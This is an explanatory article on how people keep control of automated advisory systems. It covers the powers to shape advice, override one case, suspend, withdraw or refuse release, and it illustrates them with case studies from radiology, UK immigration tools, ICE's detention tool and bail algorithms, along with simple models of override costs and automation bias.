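# Human control of automated advisory systems: who can prevent, override or halt them

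## Advisory systems and the powers people hold over them

An automated advisory system, also called a decision-support system, is software that recommends, scores or ranks while a person or body formally makes the decision. For example, a child-protection worker sees a risk score beside a new referral and decides whether to open an investigation. A doctor reads an alert about two drugs that interact and prescribes them anyway. An official asks a chatbot about benefit rules and passes the answer on to a citizen. These systems may use machine learning, fixed rules or a simple points table.

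Organisations tend to describe an advisory system by its last step, where the software advises and a human decides. This correctly identifies who signs off on the decision, but it leaves out the people who chose how the software would arrive at its advice and the people who determine whether the human may disagree with it.

### What a human signature leaves open

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces privacy rules inside the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a recommendation is the result of a chain of automated steps that determine which data count and what follows from them. The operator usually sees only the result. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say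 on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the score. The evidence comes from observers' reports, with no count of how often officers departed from the score. The EDPS calls this arrangement "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner, and recommends that where operators rely heavily on the advice, the organisation should presume that the system operates on its own.

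European law has moved in the same direction. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, only produces scores; banks grant or refuse the loans. The EU's Court of Justice, CJEU (2023), nonetheless held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision. A commentary on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes this to a finding of fact that the bank drew "strongly" on the score and that a low one led to refusal "in almost all cases". A score's legal character therefore depends on how its users act on it, so the same score could count as advice at one bank and as a decision at another.

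Operators are sometimes not allowed to override a system when they disagree with it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service ran an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of help. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy caseloads and little training. The EDPS reports that managers in some offices also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, set up an external advisory group for its 2020 grading algorithm but gave the group no power to change how the algorithm worked on pupils' results.

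Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, express the underlying principle as a chain of limits:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have authority over, and they should have authority only over what they are able to handle. In one hiring example, software scores recorded job interviews and the employer sets the passing mark. A manager who has the final say on appointments but only approves the resulting list has authority without the ability to use it, because the passing mark has already removed most of the candidates the manager might have wanted to argue about.

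An operator who has the time and permission to reject bad advice may still follow it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that this is partly a sensible response to good software, because checking a system that is nearly always right is seldom worthwhile. People therefore turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, this inattention becomes a habit that the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

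The clearest estimate of deference to AI in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the product and chose its error rate, so these figures measure deference to anything labelled as AI and do not predict how often doctors override a real tool.

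### Four roles and a ladder of powers

Four roles recur wherever an organisation uses an automated advisory system. The designer, who may work for the organisation or a supplier, sets the model, thresholds, screens and defaults (the outcomes that take effect unless someone changes them). The operator receives the advice and acts on a case. The supervisor oversees operators and may approve, reverse or review their decisions. The authoriser is the person or body that must approve a system before it goes into use. One person can hold two of these roles, and often does in small organisations.

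The powers people hold over an advisory system range from shaping its advice, through overriding it in one case, suspending the system and withdrawing it, to refusing its release. A tool already in use gives a sense of the scale at which each power operates. Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, uses software called qER to detect bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) checked 1,315 scans drawn at random from the 27,432 that 44 hospitals sent over about four months, roughly 218 a day.

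qER gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and scans that score above a threshold are flagged as priorities in the radiologist's worklist. Whoever sets the threshold therefore shapes the advice on every later scan, without knowing the patients. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. Choosing a good threshold requires the scores and correct diagnoses of many scans. The auditors had the flags but not the scores, so they could not work out how a different threshold would have performed.

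An override is a decision on one case that departs from the system's recommendation, and it does not change how the system handles later cases. A radiologist can override the tool while reading a scan, but needs the image, the patient's history and some knowledge of how the tool goes wrong. In the sample, qER flagged 165 scans and 69 of the flags were false, most often because the patient had moved. It also missed 16 of 112 bleeds. At those rates, Medica's radiologists would have about 11 false flags to reject on an average day, and two or three bleeds to find without help. The auditors rated none of the missed bleeds as significant, but they could see the tool's answer, and four of the seven authors work for its maker.

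**Suspending the system.** Suspension is a temporary stop to the use of all or part of the system. For Medica, a full stop would mean about 218 scans a day without flags. Switching a system off can be quick, but it takes longer to learn that this is necessary, because the evidence lies in patterns across many cases. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself, using daily automatic alerts, weekly dashboards and yearly reviews with users. The clinic's image viewer records whether radiologists accepted the output, sent it back for rework or rejected it for only four of the 17. To count disagreements with the rest, a supervisor will have to use error reports and corrected images. Whoever suspends a tool also needs to know how its absence will affect the work. When one Mayo algorithm failed to outline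 the arteries of the neck and brain, specialists who drew them from scratch had a median turnaround of 44 minutes instead of 19.

**Withdrawal** permanently ends a system's use, so it affects every future case. It is seldom urgent, because the system can be suspended in the meantime, and the decision depends on whether something else does the job. The Mayo team noticed that weekly runs of an algorithm for outlining the prostate had dropped to zero after a change in the clinic's technical architecture. The clinician who had proposed the tool pointed them to another model already in service, and they formally retired the unused one.

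**Refusing release.** Release approval is the decision that a system, or a new version of one, may go into use. Refusing approval prevents it from handling any cases, but the authoriser must decide from test results, with no record of ordinary use. Mayo narrows this gap with a limited rollout, in which volunteer radiologists try the algorithm in their normal work before it becomes generally available.

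People with more authority over an advisory system can affect more cases, but they rely on evidence that is further removed from each one. A radiologist who rejects a third false flag from the same scanner in one morning knows something that the head of department does not, but cannot switch the system off. Escalation means passing a decision or concern to someone with more authority, and it allows the radiologist's knowledge to reach someone who can act on it.

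### When a power is real

A person whom an organisation chart lists as holding a power may not be able to use it. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem. A stop button that does nothing is a "pseudo-option", and so is a right to object in a workplace where nobody considers objections. An expensive option, such as halting a production line, is still a real option.

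*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and which action would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so uneventful that any normal mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of a racist who oversees an admissions system and marks down the applicants it ranks highly. Their more ordinary case is a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the scores. These tasks conflict because the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

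The first three conditions together are their definition of moral responsibility, which gives the slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". This has a consequence for blame. An operator whom the screen keeps in ignorance, or whom a manager has forbidden to depart from the score, is not morally responsible for the harm on this account, whatever the procedure manual lays down. (Legal responsibility may fall differently, as the authors warn.)

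The scheme is a conceptual proposal. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. The conditions themselves are not fixed either. The EDPS's version replaces self-control with "agency" and shifts the emphasis from the operator's state of mind to the employer's conduct, because people will not override a system if they fear the consequences. The Polish offices show why this change is useful. Advisers lacked causal power where managers forbade overrides, but where managers only disapproved of them, advisers could override and had good reason not to. The original four conditions do not clearly cover this second case.

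### Three layers and one head scan

Sterz and colleagues ask what one overseer needs, while Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask how an organisation should divide the work of oversight. They propose at least three layers. Real-time oversight means watching single outputs and correcting, overriding or halting them before they do harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases over days or months and fixing problems by changing the system or the work around it, such as by retraining the model, redesigning a screen or restricting use. Compliance oversight means checking the whole arrangement against regulations and contracts. The layers consist of roles, so a radiologist who uses a tool and also corrects it is both performing the task and overseeing it in real time.

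Their worked example is a hypothetical tool like Medica's, which marks suspect regions on a head CT and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist sees that the tool has flagged a bleed where there is none, judges that the error could harm the patient, overrides the output and corrects the report, protecting that patient. Meanwhile, a clinical safety officer, whose dashboard adds up such errors, sees a pattern and assesses how much over- or under-treatment it could cause. The radiology governance committee then limits the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor, the only party in the example who can repair the model.

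There is reason to value a radiologist's disagreement with a software flag. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective comparison across several centres, found that the software raised false alarms on 12.65% of scans without a bleed, against 0.17% for radiologists. The software caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and they caught all 45 that it missed. Because they miss different bleeds, the two are worth more together than either alone, but automation bias would erase this advantage, which depends on the radiologist still reading the scan.

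The table shows which of the five powers each role in the example has. A dash means the example does not give the role that power.

| Role | Shape the advice | Override one case | Suspend | Withdraw | Refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer (vendor) | Builds and retrains the model | – | – | – | – |
| Operator (reporting radiologist) | Reports errors | Yes | Escalates | – | – |
| Supervisor (senior radiologist, clinical lead) | Can demand retraining | Audits past decisions | Yes, for some or all uses | – | – |
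| Authoriser inside (governance committee) | – | – | Limits use to certain patients | – | – |
| Authoriser outside (regulator) | Can order retraining | – | Can restrict use | Can withdraw approval | Can require re-certification |

The committee's row contains less than one would expect. Gaube and colleagues do not say who in the hospital clears the tool for its first day of use, because their framework concerns systems already in use. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists many forms of human involvement, from approving each output to re-examining one after a complaint. "Human oversight" in the EU's AI Act covers only some of these. Like Gaube and colleagues' framework, it concerns systems already in use, and it requires that the overseer be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the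 system or overriding its output.

The first column is harder to police from inside a hospital. A flag moves a scan up the worklist, so a scan without a flag may wait longer. The radiologist who eventually opens it can correct the finding but can't undo the delay.

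## How designers shape decisions through thresholds, defaults and screens

Designers make several choices before an advisory system gives any advice. They set thresholds, such as the one that moves a head scan up the radiologist's worklist. They choose which outcomes the system may recommend and which of them is the default. They also decide what the screen shows the operator about a case without further searching, and how much work it takes to disagree with the advice.

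Moving a threshold changes the advice only for cases whose scores fall between the old value and the new one. Unless someone announces the change, an operator handling one of those cases cannot tell that the old threshold would have produced different advice. Removing an outcome from the list is a blunter change, because an operator who thinks that outcome is right has to propose it without support from the system, and each such decision counts as an override. Defaults take effect when nobody acts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, the highest-scoring child-protection referrals go to investigation unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

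Operators can rarely change these settings. The people who write the rules or train the model control the outcomes and thresholds, and a supplier that hosts the software may be able to change them remotely. Managers in the organisation that uses the system may control filters and the order of work.

### The price of an override

A simple model illustrates how the effort of disagreeing can affect decisions. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real system.

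Suppose an operator believes that a piece of advice is wrong with probability p. Following wrong advice causes a loss L, and rejecting right advice causes a loss M. The operator feels only a share s of these losses, because most of the harm falls on a patient, a claimant or the employer. Overriding also costs the operator c, in time, paperwork or the risk of a reprimand. To the operator, following the advice has an expected cost of psL, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)sM + c. The operator therefore overrides when

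p > (sM + c) / (s(L + M))

Suppose that following wrong advice and overriding correct advice each cause a loss (L) of 10, and that the operator feels these losses in full. If overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 0.5, so the operator overrides whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If the paperwork for an override adds a burden (c) of 4, the threshold rises to 0.7. If the operator also feels only half of the losses (s = 0.5), it rises to 0.9. The same paperwork therefore deters people more when they are further removed from the consequences. Once c reaches sL, which happens here when s falls to 0.4, the threshold is 1, and even an operator who is certain that the advice is wrong gains nothing by overriding it.

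Designers can also make accepting the advice take effort. If accepting takes as much effort as rejecting, the two cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.5, whatever the value of s.

The model treats p as fixed, but the screen affects p too. An operator who sees only a score has little reason to doubt it, and automation bias lowers p further.

### Written reasons for rejecting IPIC's advice

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, asks staff for written reasons when they reject a recommendation from one of its immigration tools, but not when they accept one. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), suggests which case a caseworker should work on next and what action to take. It applies fixed rules that the Home Office develops itself.

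The Home Office's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) describes one version of the tool, in which staff with "manager" access (a permission level, not a job grade) filter the recommendations by age, nationality, location and other criteria. They also choose the order in which cases reach caseworkers. A caseworker who presses "Get Next" receives the case with the highest priority. A manager who wants the team to ignore certain recommendations can allocate them to a work group with no caseworkers. Before a filter change takes effect, the manager sees how many cases will enter and leave the group. Caseworkers can accept a recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

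A caseworker can accept by clicking a button and confirming that any updates are in the main case system, but must tick at least one reason and write an explanation to reject. Rejected cases stay open to revision for 20 days, and accepted cases for five.

The campaign group Privacy International, in *Automating the hostile environment*, argued that both features push officials towards acceptance, because staff with a backlog will approve whatever takes less work. The written explanation clearly adds to the work of rejecting a recommendation, while the unequal time limits leave a caseworker less time to catch a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection. However, an acceptance does not start the enforcement action by itself, since staff must still enter it in the main case system.

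The Home Office's reply appears in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's data protection and freedom-of-information laws. The department said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that it encourages staff to reject any they think inappropriate. It added that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects." It also checks a random sample of its data and rules each year. According to the manual, the written explanations are meant to help identify faults in the rules or the data.

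This reply addresses permission and pressure from above, but not the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation. The screen layout doesn't show how much that difference matters, and Privacy International's analysis gives no acceptance rates. The Home Office is better placed to find out, because IPIC's management reports count acceptances and rejections for each rule. It could ask some teams to give reasons for both and compare their decisions with those of other teams.

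The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC in that 2024 ruling, but the case was about whether the department could withhold parts of its documents. The Home Office argued that people could use details of the filters to avoid enforcement, and the Commissioner let it withhold those parts. On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a separate complaint under data protection law. Its summary of the complaint, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, describes the unequal demands on caseworkers as "design nudges" and notes that the Home Office gave migrants no information about how IPIC affected their cases.

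The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which advises whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Privacy International objects that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and that an automatic "harm score" sets the minimum time a person spends on a tag. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, in *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. Fabio Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination*, written for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the Home Office's tools in October 2026.

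Staff may also need to dispute the records a system relies on. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border watchlist system with Helios. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had to report mistakes to the owner of the original data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the faulty record. For the first ten days, the right to report an error was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), staff sent 87 correction requests in that period to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Other staff may have reported nothing because they did not know how.

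### The tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, that advises officers whether to detain people they have arrested while their deportation cases proceed. The federal judge Alvin Hellerstein described its history in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), drawing on a complaint by two detained men. In 2013 the tool could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The men alleged that ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017.

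The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed that the government had removed "release" from the risk assessment tool's recommendations to align the tool with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. An ICE spokesman said that staff could override the tool, Reuters reported, as cited in Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018).

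Officers rarely used that power. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, David Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and after the change on 5 June 2017. He assumed that the kinds of people ICE arrested did not change overnight, so a sudden shift in decisions would be evidence of the software's effect. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, but officers departed from its recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

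The 2017 revision also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds and changed the flight-risk scores. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of removing the recommendation, so the halving of releases is the combined effect of all the changes. If releases fell from 10% to 5%, the share of people detained rose only from about 90% to about 95%. Any tripling of detentions in 2017, which Above the Law attributed to the change, must therefore have come mostly from something else, such as more arrests.

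Before the change, officers had overridden "release" well over half the time and "detain" almost never. The override model can reproduce this pattern if officers feel the two kinds of error differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer feels the full loss of 10 from releasing someone who should have been detained, because others will trace the mistake to the officer. An unnecessary detention causes the same loss, but it falls on the detainee, and the officer feels only a tenth of it. If overriding requires no paperwork, this officer overrides "release" when the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 0.09, and "detain" only when that chance exceeds about 0.91. Hausman suggests instead that the pattern may reflect officers' lack of independence. In one criminal bail setting that Hausman cites, judges, who are more independent, overrode over half of detention recommendations and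 12% of release recommendations.

The figures from New York are more extreme. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed ICE's records for the plaintiffs in *Velesaca*. Among people whom the tool rated low in both flight risk and danger, the New York office detained 53% without bond before the change and more than 96% afterwards. ICE denied having a policy of refusing release, and said that officers still reviewed each case and that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. Those convictions and charges might explain a high overall detention rate, but they do less to explain the rise among people whom ICE's own tool rated low risk.

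The tool was national, so the software alone is unlikely to explain New York's departure from the average. The plaintiffs attributed it to an unannounced local policy, and Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction against that policy in March 2020. The plaintiffs later accused ICE of continuing to use the altered tool (ACLU, *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*). The case ended in a settlement that entitled everyone arrested to a fair release assessment (Bronx Times, *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice*). Even so, lawyers reported that the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*, 2025).

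ICE changed its detention policy by changing its software. A written instruction to officers would have had a similar effect but drawn more publicity, and outsiders might have read and challenged it. Kate Evans and Robert Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first outsiders to obtain the algorithm and publish its method, years after ICE began using it. They concluded that the algorithm tied detention to enforcement policy rather than to risk. Hausman suggests that agencies should be as open about policy changes they make through software as about any others.

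### More choices than yes and no

Officers who disagreed with ICE's tool had to reject its advice outright. Thomas Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should plan for a wider range of responses from the start. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change by the user that affects one case or a limited period, after which the system returns to normal. He distinguishes this from an emergency stop, which shuts the system down, and a reconfiguration, which changes it permanently.

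One of Herrmann's examples is automatic braking in lorries. Cars that join the motorway close in front can trigger it unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off near slip roads and then forget to switch it back on. A button that paused it for a set time would prevent the unwanted braking and then restore the protection by default.

Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require. For decisions on single cases, the levels are:

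1. rejecting the advice for now, until new information arrives or a deadline passes;
2. rejecting or modifying the decision in the current case;
3. changing the data, thresholds or rules for the current case;
4. changing them as an experiment, to see what happens;
5. changing them for certain types of future case;
6. intervening in several cases that affect one another.

IPIC's caseworkers act at the first two levels, since they can put a recommendation on hold or reject it. Managers can change the filters for future cases, which in Herrmann's terms is closer to reconfiguration if the change has no end date. Herrmann illustrates the middle levels with a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump is about to fail. The operator could ignore the warning, raise the amount of pressure fluctuation that counts as normal, or check whether the higher limit would have hidden past failures.

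Wider powers can cause trouble when several people share a system. Herrmann compares a good intervention to the knob on an office coffee machine that adds water to one cup without changing the next person's coffee. A benefits officer who could quietly raise a threshold for everybody would have become a designer without anyone else knowing. Herrmann therefore wants the interface to show everyone affected when an intervention begins and ends. It should also provide the information needed to decide whether to intervene, controls that are quick to reach and a way to undo the effects. If users keep making the same intervention, the organisation should consider changing the system.

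Good controls are not enough if employees are afraid to use them, and Herrmann expects that many will reject a result only if their organisation backs them. The proposal is untested. Herrmann derived its six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, and found no complete intervention interface in use that researchers could study.

### When friction helps

Herrmann also wants employees to record why they intervened, and IPIC has a similar requirement for caseworkers who reject a recommendation. Designers can use the written reasons to find faulty rules, and having to write one can make an operator think again before rejecting good advice.

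Some evidence indicates that paperwork can improve decisions. Hausman cites research by Jonathan Mummolo on the New York City Police Department. After the department began requiring more documentation for street stops, officers made fewer of them, and a larger share of their searches found contraband. This suggests that officers gave up many of the stops they had least reason to make. Stops differ from overrides, but documentation could affect overrides in the same way. Hausman notes that judges often set a high bond, or none, for defendants whom an algorithm rates as low risk, particularly when the defendant is Black. Requiring written reasons might deter some of those decisions.

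In the override model, paperwork as burdensome as a loss of 4 deters operators from overriding when they put the chance that the advice is wrong between 0.5 and 0.7. Whether this helps depends on how accurate their estimates are. If an operator puts the chance at 0.6 and that estimate is accurate, following the advice has an expected loss of 6 and overriding it a loss of 4, so the paperwork prevents a good decision. If the true chance is 0.3, the expected losses are 3 and 7, and the paperwork prevents a bad decision. An organisation that adds paperwork without checking past overrides against outcomes does not know whether it is preventing good overrides or bad ones.

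Which decision requires extra work also matters. In New York, officers had to do paperwork when they wanted to stop somebody, whereas with IPIC, caseworkers have to do it when they think the recommended enforcement action is inappropriate. If wrongful detention is the more serious error, a designer could require written reasons for every detention, whether or not the system recommended it.

Designers can instead add the same work to every case. Herrmann suggests encouraging employees to consider their own decision before they look at the system's proposal. This takes time even when the advice is right, but disagreeing takes no longer than agreeing.

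## How operators override a single recommendation

To reject a recommendation, an operator has to notice a sign of a possible error, conclude that the advice is mistaken, have permission to depart from it, act, and leave a record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a report that shows what these steps can involve for a bail judge in a large city in the eastern United States. The judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A points-based algorithm rated the defendant 4 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for the risk of missing a court date. It recommended release on the condition that the defendant report in person to the pretrial office.

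Other parts of the report give reasons for doubt. The defendant is homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial officer has recommended harsher treatment, citing a threat to victims, witnesses or the community, evidence of mental illness, and the defendant's current release on similar charges. The judge has to work out which of these facts the algorithm leaves out. It does not use where a defendant lives, but its points already reflect whether the defendant is on pretrial release, so a judge who treats that as new information may count it twice.

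Judges in this city may override the algorithm for any reason, unlike the Polish advisers whose managers forbade changes. A judge who does so must choose something else, such as detention, money bail or treatment for addiction. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that correcting a system's output requires someone as capable as the system at the original task, whereas stopping it only requires someone who can recognise a mistake. Recording the override does nothing for this defendant, but without a record nobody can later tell whether the override was a good one.

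Some wrong advice gets past the operator at every step. Of 100 wrong recommendations, an operator might notice something odd about 80, judge 70 of those to be wrong, and have the time and permission to reject 60.

### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a signal from noise. In its terms, an operator's override is a hit if the advice was wrong and a false alarm if it was right.

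Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. An operator who accepts everything makes 100 errors. An operator who catches 60 of the wrong recommendations leaves 40, but will probably also reject some of the 900 right ones. Rejecting 5% of those adds 45 errors, for a total of 85, so overriding has helped. Rejecting 8% adds 72, for a total of 112, and the organisation would have done better to let the system decide. Overriding reduces errors only if the operator rejects fewer than 60 of the 900 right recommendations, or about 6.7%.

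More generally, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects, and f the share of right ones that the operator rejects. Overriding reduces errors when

f < h × e / (1 − e)

This condition holds whenever more than half of all overrides are hits. In the example, 60 of 105 overrides (57%) are hits at the lower false-alarm rate, and 60 of 132 (45%) at the higher one. An organisation can therefore check whether overriding helps by following up only the overridden cases, if it can find out whether the operator or the system was right in each.

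The formula assumes only two options, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. With more options, an operator can replace one mistake with another. If only 48 of the 60 hits end in the right decision, the break-even point falls to 5.3%.

A more accurate system also leaves the operator fewer errors to correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an operator who catches 60% of them and rejects 5% of the right ones removes 12 errors but adds 49, so overriding now does more harm than good even though the operator is as skilled as before.

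Operators also differ in how suspicious they must be before they reject advice. The table shows the effect of changing only this threshold while an operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong stays the same. It uses the standard model, in which suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of advice, with the same width but a higher average for wrong advice.

| How readily the operator rejects advice | Wrong advice caught (of 100) | Right advice rejected (of 900) | Errors left |
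|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 80 | 131 | 151 |
| As in the example | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Reluctantly | 40 | 14 | 74 |

A manager who urges staff to challenge the system more often may therefore increase errors. Giving staff more time or better information could raise hits without adding false alarms. The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the operator in the middle row does the least harm of the three. Under that assumption, even the operator who rejects advice readily does less harm than one who accepts everything.

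### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in *Radiology* in 2023, reports an experiment that can be used to estimate how often people override wrong advice and how often they override right advice. Radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Giving the right rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a hit. A radiologist who gave the wrong rating despite a right suggestion must have rejected good advice.

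Readers with more experience were more likely to rate a mammogram correctly when the suggestion was wrong, though the moderately experienced readers, at 24.8%, were much closer to the inexperienced ones than to the very experienced. But all three groups also gave the wrong rating to roughly a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion. Over the 40 test images, these rates imply about 15 errors for an inexperienced reader, 14 for a moderately experienced one and between 11 and 12 for a very experienced one. Someone who copied every suggestion would have made 12 errors, because 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

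The most experienced readers therefore had about as many false alarms as hits, with a product that the researchers had made wrong 30% of the time. If the product had been wrong 10% of the time, their false alarms would have far outnumbered their hits. This comparison is harsh on the radiologists, since some of the false alarms may be disagreements between neighbouring categories that would not change a patient's care.

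Experience mattered most when the suggestion overstated the danger, which inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the other groups to follow. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI markings. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 out of 30 to 7. The moderately experienced readers' fell from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers' stayed at 19. With so few readers, the exact figures mean little, but the groups fall in the same order as in the mammogram experiment.

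Automation may not be the main reason people follow bad advice. *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, Barot's 2024 review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which doctors made diagnoses with advice that researchers labelled as coming from an AI or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but bad advice worsened their diagnoses whichever label it had. Barot suggests that the doctors may have been swayed because they had not yet formed their own view. If so, Herrmann's proposal that employees consider their own decision first should help with human advice as well.

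Barot also reports on psychiatric clinicians who chose treatments for fictitious patients. Those who saw a machine-learning system's recommendations did about as well as those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those working without it.

### The judges who improved on the algorithm

Researchers running experiments like these have the advantage of knowing the right answer. When a bail judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come back for trial, so nobody can tell whether the override was right.

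Angelova and colleagues estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released, using records of 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have detained, and the researchers based their estimates on what those people did next. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge could do better than the algorithm only by making better choices about whom to release, not by releasing more or fewer people.

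The judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain. On average, their overrides raised misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

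These shares depend on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without those estimates, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all the detainees would have behaved or all would have misbehaved. The researchers got similar results with several other estimation methods and definitions of misconduct, so the finding is more robust than that range suggests, although it comes from one city and one points-based tool.

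The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and did so for defendants who were similar on the algorithm's inputs. A judge's override rate therefore doesn't show how good the overrides are. To find out what the better judges were doing differently, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed this model, which suggests that they used relevant information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so whatever else they relied on mostly added noise to their decisions.

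Some of that noise had identifiable sources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey about when to impose money bail, they placed far more importance than the better judges did on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

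Outside pressure can also change how often judges override, without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the cost of a decision. In the override model, a judge who departs from the recommendation would then face a higher c.

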